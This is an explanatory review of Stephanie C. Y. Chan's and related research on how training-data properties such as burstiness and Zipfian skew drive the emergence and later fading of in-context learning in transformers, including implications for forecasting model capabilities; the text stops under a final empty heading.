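# What Stephanie C. Y. Chan's research on training data implies for predicting model capabilities

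## 2022: Training data decides whether in-context learning appears

Stephanie C. Y. Chan is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies how AI systems come to learn from examples in their input. Chan's doctorate, at Princeton, was in computational neuroscience, and the later work similarly treats AI systems as objects to experiment on. Since 2022, Chan and various co-authors have trained small neural networks on artificial data, changed one property of the data at a time, and recorded which abilities appear. The results bear on how well anyone can predict a model's abilities from its training.

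Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or in some experiments images) through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each token should influence the representation of the others. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what every layer computes. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower the training loss, a measure of prediction error. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and a user steers the model through the prompt, the input it receives.

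A trained model can reach a right answer in two ways. With in-weights learning (IWL), it uses what training stored in its weights. For example, it can translate the French *chat* as "cat" because its training text contained plenty of French. With in-context learning (ICL), it uses examples or information in the prompt, and its weights don't change. For example, if a prompt pairs the invented word *dax* with "spoon", the model can answer "spoon" when *dax* comes up again.

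ICL drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples, though nobody had trained it to do so, and smaller models had shown little of this ability. Many researchers concluded that such abilities come with scale, and the view is still common. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes ICL as emerging with size and not apparent in smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, puts the original threshold at around 100 billion parameters but adds that it keeps falling as methods improve. This decline suggests that ICL depends on more than size.

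### The Omniglot experiment

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. Natural text differs from the datasets of ordinary supervised learning in that a few words are very common, most are rare, and meanings shift with context. It is also bursty, meaning that a word that appears once in a passage is likely to appear there again. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses its own text as an example: the word "burstiness" appears several times in it but never in most documents.

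Chan and colleagues reasoned that such data lie between two familiar kinds of training. In the first, items recur regularly with the same labels, so a network can memorise them. In the second, which researchers had deliberately used to train networks for few-shot learning, every episode brings new items or new labels, so memorising doesn't help and the network has to use the context. Text combines the two. Common words recur often enough to memorise, while a rare word tends to appear in a cluster, so its earlier occurrences help with the later ones.

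They tested the idea on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class, and in the basic set-up each class kept the same number as its label throughout training. A training sequence consisted of eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, whose label the transformer had to predict.

In slides for a talk on the study, Chan and colleagues show a bursty sequence whose eight labels are 821, 821, 45, 216, 579, 821, 216, 216. If the query is a new drawing of the character labeled 821, the network can either recall the label from its weights or find similar drawings earlier in the sequence and copy their label. The character labeled 216 also appears three times, so the network can't just give the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the classes are drawn at random and the query's class is almost never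 among the eight, so the network almost always has to rely on its weights.

On the bursty sequence both routes give 821. The loss is the same whichever the network uses, so a low training loss says nothing about which of the two abilities it has acquired. Two further tests, without any weight updates, separate them:

- **The ICL test** uses two characters that the network never saw in training, with four drawings of each, and assigns them the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence. Nothing in the weights can help. The score considers only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2.
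- **The IWL test** uses characters from training with their usual labels, but leaves the query's class out of the context. Only memory can help, and chance is about 1/1,600.

### What happened when the data changed

The first experiment varied the share of bursty sequences in the training data. As that share rose, ICL improved and IWL got worse. In some runs, ICL declined as training went on, which Chan and co-authors studied further the following year.

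Next they held the bursty share at 90% and raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer. ICL improved again and IWL fell. Fewer exposures to each class do not fully explain the fall, because the network with 1,600 classes memorised more slowly even when exposures per class were equal. Rotating and mirroring the characters gave 12,800 classes and shifted the balance further towards ICL. That last step changed slightly more than the number of classes, because some characters look the same after rotation or reflection, so the same image could carry more than one label.

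Giving each class several possible labels independently increased ICL. A character kept one of its labels throughout a sequence, much as an ambiguous word tends to keep one sense within a document. The more labels each class had, the stronger the ICL. Variation within a class also increased ICL, which surprised the experimenters. They compared classes consisting of one unchanging image, classes with added pixel noise, and classes with the full set of 20 people's drawings. ICL tended to be stronger when characters were harder to recognise, because the difficulty hampered memorising more than it hampered comparison with the context.

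In all of these experiments, more of one ability meant less of the other. Large language models have both, so Chan and colleagues also varied how evenly the classes occur. In a Zipfian distribution, the class of rank *x* has probability proportional to 1/*x*^α, where a larger exponent α means more skew. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the terms 1/*x* sum to about 10.03 over all ranks and to about 2.93 over the first ten. The ten most common classes therefore take 2.93/10.03, or 29%, of all draws, against 0.08% under a uniform distribution. Nearly half of the draws still go to classes beyond the hundredth rank. The shares below are calculated from the formula, and the last two columns give the findings of Chan and colleagues.

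| Exponent α | Ten commonest classes | Classes beyond rank 100 | ICL | IWL of common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.08% | 99.2% | high | none |
| 1 | 29% | 48% | high | high |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.004% | lost | present, but weaker than at milder skew |

At α = 1 the network has both abilities, and the classes' shares of the data suggest why. The common classes recur often enough for the network to store them in its weights. The rest are too rare to memorise (the network didn't at any exponent), but they make up so much of the data that the loss stays high unless the network learns to use the context. With much more skew, the rare classes hardly contribute to the loss, and the pressure towards ICL disappears. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call this intriguing, but warn that the best exponent may differ in another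 training regime.

The coexistence also depends somewhat on how one scores the test. When the network could answer with any label, not just 0 or 1, the α = 1 models did noticeably worse on the ICL test, though still above chance. They were less likely to answer with a label from the context. They did well when they had to choose between 0 and 1, so they had the ability but a weaker tendency to use it. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two.

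In-context learning also depended on the model's architecture. Chan and colleagues gave the same sequences to two older designs, a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward. They matched the transformer's depth, layer size and approximate parameter count, and tried 15 settings of the learning rate schedule for each version. No recurrent network scored above chance on the ICL test. A stronger tendency to memorise cannot explain the failure, since the transformers also matched or slightly beat the recurrent networks on IWL.

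### Replications in a smaller network and in people

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, simplified the set-up to see what produces these effects. Reddy replaced the images with noisy random vectors, and the transformer with two attention layers, each with one attention unit, or head, followed by a small classifier. The main patterns remained, with more classes, more copies of the query's class and more variation within classes all favouring ICL over IWL, and an exponent of 1 allowing both.

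In this network, ICL comes from an induction head, a two-step circuit. In the first layer, each label takes in the content of the item just before it. In the second layer, the query attends to a label carrying content similar to its own, and the network copies that label to the output. Reddy suggests that the data affects ICL because memorising and the induction head compete to reduce the loss. Many classes or noisy classes slow down memorising, while repeated items help the induction head form sooner. Whichever solution brings the loss close to zero first leaves little error for the other to learn from. Under a Zipfian distribution, the network memorises the common classes early, but the rare ones keep the loss high until the induction head forms, and memorising then stops.

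The circuit forms abruptly. For a long time the network only learns to guess among the eight labels in its context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and then accuracy jumps. Reddy traces the jump to three nested components, one in each attention layer and one in the classifier, with the later-learned ones progressing very slowly until the first has developed. When the total number of labels was cut to eight, every label appeared in every sequence, so learning to guess among those present no longer improved accuracy. Only two of six runs then found the ICL solution, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions and samples. In this case, even complete knowledge of the data distribution would have given only a probability that ICL would appear.

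Reddy's network always ended up with IWL if any of its sequences were non-bursty, whereas the 2022 Omniglot transformer acquired ICL even with 10% of its sequences non-bursty. The trade-off between ICL and IWL also varies. In the image experiments of *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025), burstiness improved ICL and slowed IWL early on, but IWL finished at the same level regardless of burstiness.

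The training distribution also affects how people learn. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people a version of the task. Each participant saw seven images and seven numbers in a ring, with a query image in the middle that matched one of the seven. The right answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the matching image. Participants weren't told this rule, but they could discover it or memorise each image's number.

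After training on a uniform distribution, people scored 86% on new images, where only the rule works, and 7% on items where only memory works. After training on a distribution with an exponent of 4, they scored 17% and 97%. Accuracy during training averaged about 86% and showed no effect of the distribution, so training scores alone could not have distinguished the two groups. Small transformers behaved similarly, switching from the rule to memory at an exponent of about 1.

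Their results give less support to the idea of a sweet spot at that value. At an exponent of 1, roughly half of their transformers solved the ICL test and half stayed at chance, and the few that showed some of both abilities did poorly. A composite distribution worked better. When half of the queries came from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one with exponent 2, about 62% of transformers and 34% of people learned both strategies. So the benefit seems to come from mixing much-repeated and rarely repeated items, which a Zipfian distribution does only in some set-ups. The order of the examples affected people and transformers differently. People did better on the rule when the diverse examples came first, and did no worse on memory, while transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first.

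Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also found no effective ICL in LSTMs, but they cite other work in which recurrent and even simple feed-forward networks acquire it under specific conditions. The 2022 comparison is best read as evidence of a large difference in how readily the architectures acquire ICL, not as proof that only transformers can.

### Repetition in natural text

Sequences of labelled characters resemble text in only a few respects, so whether burstiness matters in real language training has to be tested separately. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small language models on web text and varied how many passages contained a repeated word pair. Induction heads were weaker when fewer passages did, and at the lowest level none formed.

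They then generated text from natural word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities: how often a token recurs in a passage, and how reliably the same token follows it as before. Both had to be high enough. With recurrence at 10%, induction heads formed once reliability reached 30%, but with reliability at 10% they did not form at any level of recurrence. Clustering is therefore not enough if the earlier occurrence of a token does not help to predict what follows the later one. In fully synthetic data, a Zipfian distribution mattered only near the threshold for induction heads to form, a smaller role than in the Omniglot study. Model size did not significantly affect when the heads formed.

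However, few-shot ICL often requires more than the copying that induction heads do. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short strings of random tokens to natural text, each repeated immediately. With equal compute, in models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, this raised induction-head activity but did almost nothing to improve scores on standard few-shot benchmarks. At the largest size, the best model trained with added repetition averaged 24.3, against 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone, which did best on a second set of simple few-shot tasks. Because natural text is already bursty, the experiment shows only that extra copying practice adds little, and leaves open whether a model could do without repetition.

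Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained billion-parameter models on ordinary text but excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that a model could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. Accuracy at repeating random sequences dropped by 66%. On 34 tasks whose answers a model must produce for itself, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China, the altered model scored 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. The main comparison used only one run per condition and the scores are low, but supplemental runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

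This limits which conclusions can be carried over from 2022. In the Omniglot test, the right label is always in the context, so the test measures ICL by copying, and a link between repetition and copying may not extend to the rest of few-shot learning. But Şahin and colleagues removed only the reward for exact copying. The model still read the repeated words, and topics still came in clusters, so the text was still bursty.

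ICL may depend on a looser kind of similarity than exact repetition. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as two sentences that each report a rate for some year. They counted phrases as parallel if a training step on the first improved prediction of the second. They then corrupted the second phrase of each pair and continued training GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters. ICL accuracy fell by 51% relative to training on clean text, compared with 2% when they corrupted the same number of random tokens. A large drop remained even when they excluded exact repetitions. The models already had some ICL at the start, so the experiment shows that corrupting parallel phrases can reduce the ability, but not that such phrases first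 produced it. Still, parallel phrases resemble bursty sequences in that related items appear close together and the earlier one helps predict the later one.

### Data or scale?

Chan and colleagues conclude in their slides that "Large-scale data and models are not necessary". This is correct for the Omniglot task. The transformer had about 831,000 parameters, some 120,000 times fewer than the textbook threshold of 100 billion, and it acquired ICL only when its training data was suitable. Model size cannot explain that difference because it was the same in both cases.

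Because the experiment holds model size roughly constant, it cannot measure what size contributes. It therefore does not support the claim that in-context learning depends on data rather than scale. Success at matching handwritten characters also does not show how large a model must be to pick up an unfamiliar task from a few lines of text.

In the 2022 study's terms, the size of a language model also shifts the balance between IWL and ICL. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), smaller models often disregard examples with flipped labels and rely on what they learned in training, while sufficiently large ones can use labels unrelated to the content.

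Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, gave the same 100 puzzles on eight-bit strings to models of language, genomes, proteins, images, number sequences and time series. All six kinds of model showed ICL. It tended to strengthen with size within a family, but not steadily. The genome models peaked at 7 billion parameters rather than 40 billion, and one protein family peaked at 764 million. A chess model showed no ICL and a music model showed hardly any. The training data may not be the reason, because both models were small and, as Breslow and colleagues caution, a different prompt format might have succeeded.

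Comparisons of training sources give cleaner evidence for the role of data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), training sequences generated through self-play improved ICL on all six test tasks. Sequences from random programs produced little ICL, and sequences from a random grammar helped mainly with recall. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues argue from information theory that a model's performance in context depends mathematically on the mix of tasks in its training data, and that ICL is therefore a predictable result of next-token training. Their argument applies to data like the model's training data, and they count any fall in loss with more context as ICL, which is much easier to achieve than solving a new task from examples.

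Parameter count is a poor guide for forecasters when the training data change, because two models of equal size and similar training loss may differ in whether they can use a prompt's examples at all. The properties that Chan and colleagues identified can be measured before training begins, but they do not yet give forecasters a numerical prediction. The favourable exponent, the tolerable share of non-bursty data and the strength of the trade-off all shifted from one small experiment to the next, and Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that no framework yet predicts the scale at which few-shot ICL will emerge or the kinds of data that will produce it.

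## 2023 to 2025: In-context learning that appears and then fades

In the experiments reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning (ICL) emerged, peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, a pattern they call transience. This result is a counterexample to an assumption people often make when predicting what a model can do, that an ability, once acquired, will last as long as further training lowers the loss. Developers rely on the same assumption when they overtrain a small model, which means training it on far more data than its size calls for, so that it performs well and still takes little compute to run.

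Stephanie Chan was joint first author. Aaditya Singh's doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), lists the original observation among Singh's contributions and credits Chan with co-leading the work and supplying the initial code from the 2022 study.

The 2022 runs stopped after 500,000 training steps, before ICL peaked. Singh and colleagues kept the Omniglot task and a 12-layer transformer, made every training sequence bursty, and trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the training sequences reached 100%, but accuracy on the ICL test rose and then declined, while accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly.

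The declines in some of the 2022 runs were less surprising, because their training data included non-bursty sequences, which reward memorising. In the new runs, every context contained the query's character with its correct label, so ICL could solve the whole training task by itself, but it still faded.

Repeated sequences can't explain the result either, because the longest runs used only 1.6 billion of about 10^27 possible sequences. But individual drawings did recur. With 1.6 billion queries spread across 32,000 drawings, each drawing appeared about 50,000 times, giving the model ample opportunity to memorise it.

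### What delays the fading

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. The 18-layer model peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and ICL declined at a similar rate at every depth. Width, the size of the vector that represents each token, mattered more. Wider networks had higher peaks and gentler declines. To find out why, Singh and colleagues also trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could. Extra width consistently helped IWL but not ICL. They concluded that a wider network probably gives the two strategies more room, so they interfere less with each other.

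More classes also raised the peak and slowed the decline, while more drawings per class raised the peak but made the decline steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 image-label pairs, 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each sustained ICL better than 1,600 classes with 160. A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak and made the decline shallow, but with an exponent of 2, ICL never emerged.

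All of these changes only postponed the fading. L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, seemed to stop it during the runs. But it left the network with little or no IWL, and the fading returned when the penalty was too strong. The only way Singh and colleagues found to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

They also replaced the drawings with the vectors that Meta's LLaMA language models use to represent words and word pieces, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. ICL peaked lower and faded sooner than with drawings. With some starting weights it never appeared, but whenever it did, it later faded. The fading is therefore not specific to images. The result is weaker evidence about language, because the task was still to match labelled items.

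### What takes the place of in-context learning

One observation fitted poorly with the 2023 account that ICL gives way to IWL. Accuracy on an IWL test improved when the experimenters put the correct label in the context, even though it was attached to the wrong character. That label would not have helped a network that relied purely on memory.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), with Chan as co-senior author, followed this up in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They reproduced the fading in a network small enough to analyze part by part. It had two attention layers with eight heads each, and none of the feed-forward layers that usually sit between attention layers. Each context held two image-label pairs, one of them from the query's class.

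They tested it in four ways. In the table, X and Y are characters that training always paired with 24 and 25 respectively, and A and B are other characters. The query is a drawing of X.

| Test | Example of a context | Answer scored as correct | Strategy that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | ICL |
| IWL | A and B with their usual labels | 24 | IWL |
| CIWL | A 24, B 25 | 24 | CIWL or IWL |
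| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | ICL (CIWL gives 24) |

In context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the network picks among the labels in the prompt but uses the pairings stored in its weights to decide which one belongs to the query. The Flip test shows which strategy dominates when ICL and CIWL would give different answers. Pure ICL scores 1 and pure CIWL scores 0.

ICL dominated early. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could do both ICL and CIWL, and the Flip score fell as the balance shifted towards CIWL. By the end of training, the Flip score was 0 and accuracy on the CIWL test was 98.7%. Pure IWL hardly developed. Even in a run 16 times as long, the network scored 0.08% on the IWL test, where chance was 0.008%. ICL had therefore given way to CIWL, and the earlier IWL test had missed most of what the network memorised because it left the correct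 label out of the context.

The two strategies use the same second-layer heads but differ in the first layer. ICL uses the same kind of induction circuit that Reddy found, in which the first layer ties each label to the character before it and the second layer compares and copies. In CIWL, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead. Singh and colleagues think these heads convert the label into something like a typical image of the character it belonged to in training, though they could not verify this directly.

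Weight swaps between checkpoints support this picture and show that the switch takes place in the first layer. When the experimenters put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very beginning of training. When they instead fixed the first layer at its state from a given point in training, the balance between ICL and CIWL stopped changing from then on.

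### Why it emerges in the first place

On ordinary bursty data, CIWL's slow development evidently helps to build the parts that ICL needs, which may explain why ICL appears at all even though CIWL dominates in the end. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only ICL could solve, by shuffling the labels for every sequence. The network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned ICL quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from a normal run and held that layer fixed.

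That finished layer came from a network that had gone through a phase of ICL, so it might have kept traces of ICL. The experimenters therefore trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve. Its second layer also enabled ICL, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. The layer was too undeveloped before then and had probably become too specialised afterwards.

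Whether ICL appears also depends on when the network switches to bursty data. When the same CIWL-only network switched early, ICL appeared and then faded, but when it switched after CIWL had fully formed, ICL never appeared. This may explain why memorising dominated from the start on some data sets in the 2022 study.

CIWL helps ICL more than ICL helps CIWL. Blocking first-layer heads from attending to the previous token prevented ICL from forming, but CIWL still developed on much the same schedule, so ICL is not a necessary step toward CIWL.

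Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and they captured it in a small mathematical model. Four sets of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, start at random and move towards target values. ICL needs *a*, *b* and *c*, while CIWL needs *d*, *b* and *c*. The shared *b* and *c* stand for the second layer, and *a* and *d* for the two possible roles of the first. In words, the loss is:

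(ICL error + μ) × CIWL error + α × overlap of *a* and *d*

Because the two errors multiply, progress on either strategy lowers the loss. Perfect CIWL brings the product to zero, but the constant μ means that perfect ICL alone leaves it slightly above zero. The last term makes the strategies compete by raising the loss when the model keeps both *a* and *d*. CIWL takes longer to learn because *d* has 160 numbers and *a* has only 20. In simulations, ICL forms first, then *d* catches up and drives *a* back to zero. When μ is set to zero, ICL still forms first but does not fade.

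The model's designers built in the handicap and the competition as assumptions, so it is unsurprising that the model reproduces the fading. The model also produced an effect they had not deliberately built in, which was that CIWL got briefly worse just as ICL was nearly complete. When they looked again at the real network's loss, they found the same bump.

If ICL fades because of a small handicap, as in the model, removing the handicap should preserve it. Singh and colleagues suspected that the handicap came from having to match two different drawings of a character, whereas CIWL matches a drawing to a fixed label. To test this, they made the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising was no easier. In the small network, ICL now emerged and persisted, with the Flip score approaching 1. ICL also showed no sign of declining in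 a 12-layer transformer like the one from 2023, although without the change it had only partly faded over the same period.

This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, since a change to the data had the predicted effect. The implications for language models are uncertain. A repeated word in a text is the same token each time, which might help copying persist. But the examples in a few-shot prompt usually differ from the question, as the drawings did in the runs where ICL faded.

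### Does in-context learning have to fade?

Even small networks trained this way do not always end up with CIWL. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers to their two-layer network, the main result held, but with only five drawings per class, ICL faded and then came back. With few classes and few drawings, the network also developed much more pure IWL.

Shared circuits can't be the whole explanation either. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, and attributes it to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity.

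Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer a more general theory in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*. (Bryan Chan is a different researcher from Stephanie Chan, whom they thank for comments.) They model a network as using, for each input, whichever of two predictors has the lower expected error. The in-weights predictor improves with each additional example of an item. The in-context predictor can be more accurate at first, but irrelevant items in the context keep its error from falling below a certain level. On this account, ICL fades only for items where the in-weights predictor eventually becomes more accurate.

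Their experiments mostly agree. ICL faded with moderate noise in the inputs but persisted with twice as much noise, which makes memorising harder. They then considered the case from 2023, where either strategy can solve the task completely. On synthetic data with one relevant example in the context, ICL lasted for millions of steps. On Omniglot, with one relevant and one irrelevant example, it weakened after a few million steps but did not vanish.

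One result went against the theory. On very noisy Omniglot images, the network lost ICL even though a network trained only to memorise never became more accurate than one trained with relevant contexts. Bryan Chan and colleagues call this their most surprising case. They also acknowledge that they cannot measure which strategy is better when both can be perfect, so their theory is hard to use for prediction in that case, which is the one that made the 2023 result surprising. The theory does fit the experiment with identical drawings, where removing a disadvantage of ICL was enough to preserve it.

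The variety of the data may also determine whether fading happens. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where each state depends only on the one before. A network can estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains, or it can use the sequence to recognise the training chain and recall its stored probabilities. The second method is a hybrid somewhat like CIWL.

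With few chains, the networks memorised them, but with an intermediate number they found the general solution and later abandoned it. The time the general solution lasted rose so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues infer a second threshold, beyond which the network can't store the chains reliably and keeps the general solution indefinitely. If language is varied enough to exceed such a threshold, ICL would not fade in this way, but nobody has located the threshold for a language model.

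### Evidence from language models

Singh and colleagues did not test any large language models in 2023, and they called this perhaps their most significant limitation. They suggested that language may delay the fading because it has many distinct items and a Zipfian distribution. They also noted that weight decay, which is closely related to L2 regularization, improves language models mainly late in training, and speculated that this might be when ICL would otherwise fade.

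Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. They then asked the questions again with a different, invented city stated in the prompt. The original model gave the city from the prompt all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice and produced a wrong name twice. This shows that a model can answer from memory instead of the prompt when it has just been fine-tuned on the relevant facts. It does not show a general loss of ICL during ordinary training.

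Checkpoints of openly released models are more informative. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024), Wang, Tang and colleagues followed several model families, including Pythia, Amber and OLMo, through training. They separated two components of ICL. Task recognition means using the examples only to identify a familiar task, which they measured by giving the examples random labels. Task learning means learning from the examples how inputs pair with labels, which they measured by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. From one checkpoint to the next, one component often improved while the other got worse, in some models more than half the time. In the Pythia family, this competition was mostly weaker in larger models. Accuracy with correct labels was still best at the end of training, so the fluctuations did not add up to a general decline.

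Two recent results from OLMo-2, an open model family, suggest that in-context learning persists as training continues. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could retrieve the right one of several arbitrary labels. The 7-billion-parameter model could do so after 630 billion tokens of training, and its margin in favour of the right label fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.72, by 3.9 trillion tokens. But the test used thirty prompts of each type at five checkpoints, so it could easily have missed temporary losses. The 1-billion-parameter model never managed the task.

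*From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on a task that requires composing an answer. The model ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts after 3.9 trillion tokens, and on 64% after 5 billion more. The developers had changed the data mixture in between, so the improvement may not come from longer training, but it shows that ICL could still improve at that stage.

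In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found less stable behaviour in two newer open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. In a test similar to the Flip test, they gave the models examples with flipped labels, such as film reviews with "positive" and "negative" exchanged, so that following the prompt meant going against what the model had memorised. During training, the models repeatedly switched between following the prompt and relying on memory, while ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable.

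These switches can be abrupt. In another of their tests, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model must calculate the next sum rather than continue the count. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. This test sets calculation against a pattern in the prompt, not against memory, but it shows how quickly a model's strategy can change.

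Random jitter in the weights is unlikely to explain the swings, since a single training step hardly changed the results and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without eliminating them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which kind prevails. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training on data selected to favour one kind, and the model settled into the matching behaviour. This resembles the competition in the small networks, except that either kind of circuit can win.

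Their models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as is considered optimal for their size, the kind of overtraining that worried Singh and colleagues. If ICL faded steadily in language models, these models should have shown some sign of it. Instead, they tended to follow the prompt more often with more training and more parameters, though not reliably. The results also differed between data sets. Across checkpoints, scores on two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, so a model that relied on memory for one set often did not for the other.

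These results don't show whether ICL would eventually fade in a large language model. The OLMo-2 studies sample too few checkpoints or include a change of data, and Wen and colleagues could follow their models only to the end of ordinary pretraining. In the Omniglot experiments, ICL still looked persistent when the 2022 runs stopped.

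## 2025 onwards: Predicting when an ability will appear

Explaining why an ability appears or fades is not enough to forecast it. Chan says she aims to understand modern AI systems much as neuroscientists and cognitive scientists try to understand the brain. She doesn't mention prediction in that description, so any use to forecasters has to come from her results.

Singh and colleagues closed their 2025 paper on fading with four lessons for people who study model behaviour. Models often learn surprising strategies, even for simple tasks. These strategies can change during training even when they look stable at a given moment. A strategy that dominates later can influence how an earlier one develops, which they call "backwards hysteresis". Competing strategies can also help each other.

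These lessons are mainly warnings, and none gives a date or model size at which an ability will appear. The one about backwards hysteresis complicates extrapolating from the abilities a model already shows, because ICL emerged in the small network with the help of a strategy that had not yet become dominant.

### How long the plateau lasts

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) come closer to a numerical forecast in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Chan is one of the four authors, but only as an adviser. The team studied how long a transformer takes to learn sparse attention, attention concentrated on the few tokens that matter. Induction heads depend on sparse attention in both of their layers.

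They began with a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each input is a sequence of *T* random vectors with *d* numbers each, and the right answer is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model has to learn the transformation, which it stores in a weight matrix, and learn to attend only to the last vector.

At the start, attention is uniform, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/*T* of what reaches the weights, and their learning signal is very weak. The attention scores get no signal at all, because the weights start at zero and the output is the same wherever the model attends. The weights therefore have to improve first. Once they have improved slightly, attending to the relevant vector lowers the error a little, so attention shifts towards it. This strengthens the signal to the weights, which makes correct attention more useful. The loss stays almost flat for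 a long time and then drops sharply.

Let *w* be the progress of the weights and *a* the extra attention score of the relevant vector, and let *B* be the number of times that vector appears in the sequence. Near the start of training, the two quantities obey

d*w*/d*t* = λ(1 + *a*) and d*a*/d*t* = λ*w*, where λ = *B*/(*T*√*d*).

Each quantity speeds up the other's growth, so both soon grow exponentially at rate λ. The length of the plateau is then proportional to 1/λ, or *T*√*d*/*B*, apart from a logarithmic factor that changes slowly. With 512 vectors of 64 numbers, for example, *T*√*d*/*B* is 4,096 if the relevant vector is shown once and 1,024 if it is shown four times. Simulations of the toy model matched the theory closely, with fitted exponents of 0.99 for *T*, 0.49 for *d* and −0.99 for *B*.

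Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant vector was marked and could appear at any position. They also trained a four-layer transformer on associative recall, a standard test of ICL. Each sequence consists of pairs of tokens followed by a query. In YI AX UR ZY CA Z, for example, the query is Z and the answer is Y, because Y followed Z earlier. The pairings change from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help.

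Power laws again fitted the length of the plateau. The table shows how much the plateau lengthens or shortens when one quantity doubles, calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Quantity doubled | Toy model | Two-layer transformer | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence length (in recall, number of pairs) | × 2.0 | × 1.7 | × 4.8 |
| Vector dimension (in recall, vocabulary size) | × 1.4 | × 2.4 | × 1.7 |
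| Repetitions of the relevant item | × 0.5 | × 0.6 | no exponent fitted |

The law has the same form across systems, but its exponents differ, and using the wrong one quickly leads to large errors. If the number of pairs rises sixteenfold, the toy exponent implies a plateau about 16 times as long, while the exponent for associative recall implies one 512 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the recall exponent is high because two layers have to learn sparse attention together, but they leave this for future work.

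Details of training also matter. In the first task, keeping the relevant vector in one place halved the exponent for sequence length, from 0.58 to 0.29. Replacing Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, with plain gradient descent raised that exponent from 0.57 to 1.07 and slowed learning by a factor of up to almost 100. Doubling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by only about 4%.

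A forecaster would therefore have to refit the exponents for each combination of task, architecture and training method. Zucchet and colleagues also fitted their laws to runs in which the ability had already appeared. The fits are very good, but using them to forecast means assuming the same law holds for tasks harder than those used to fit it.

### What repetition speeds up

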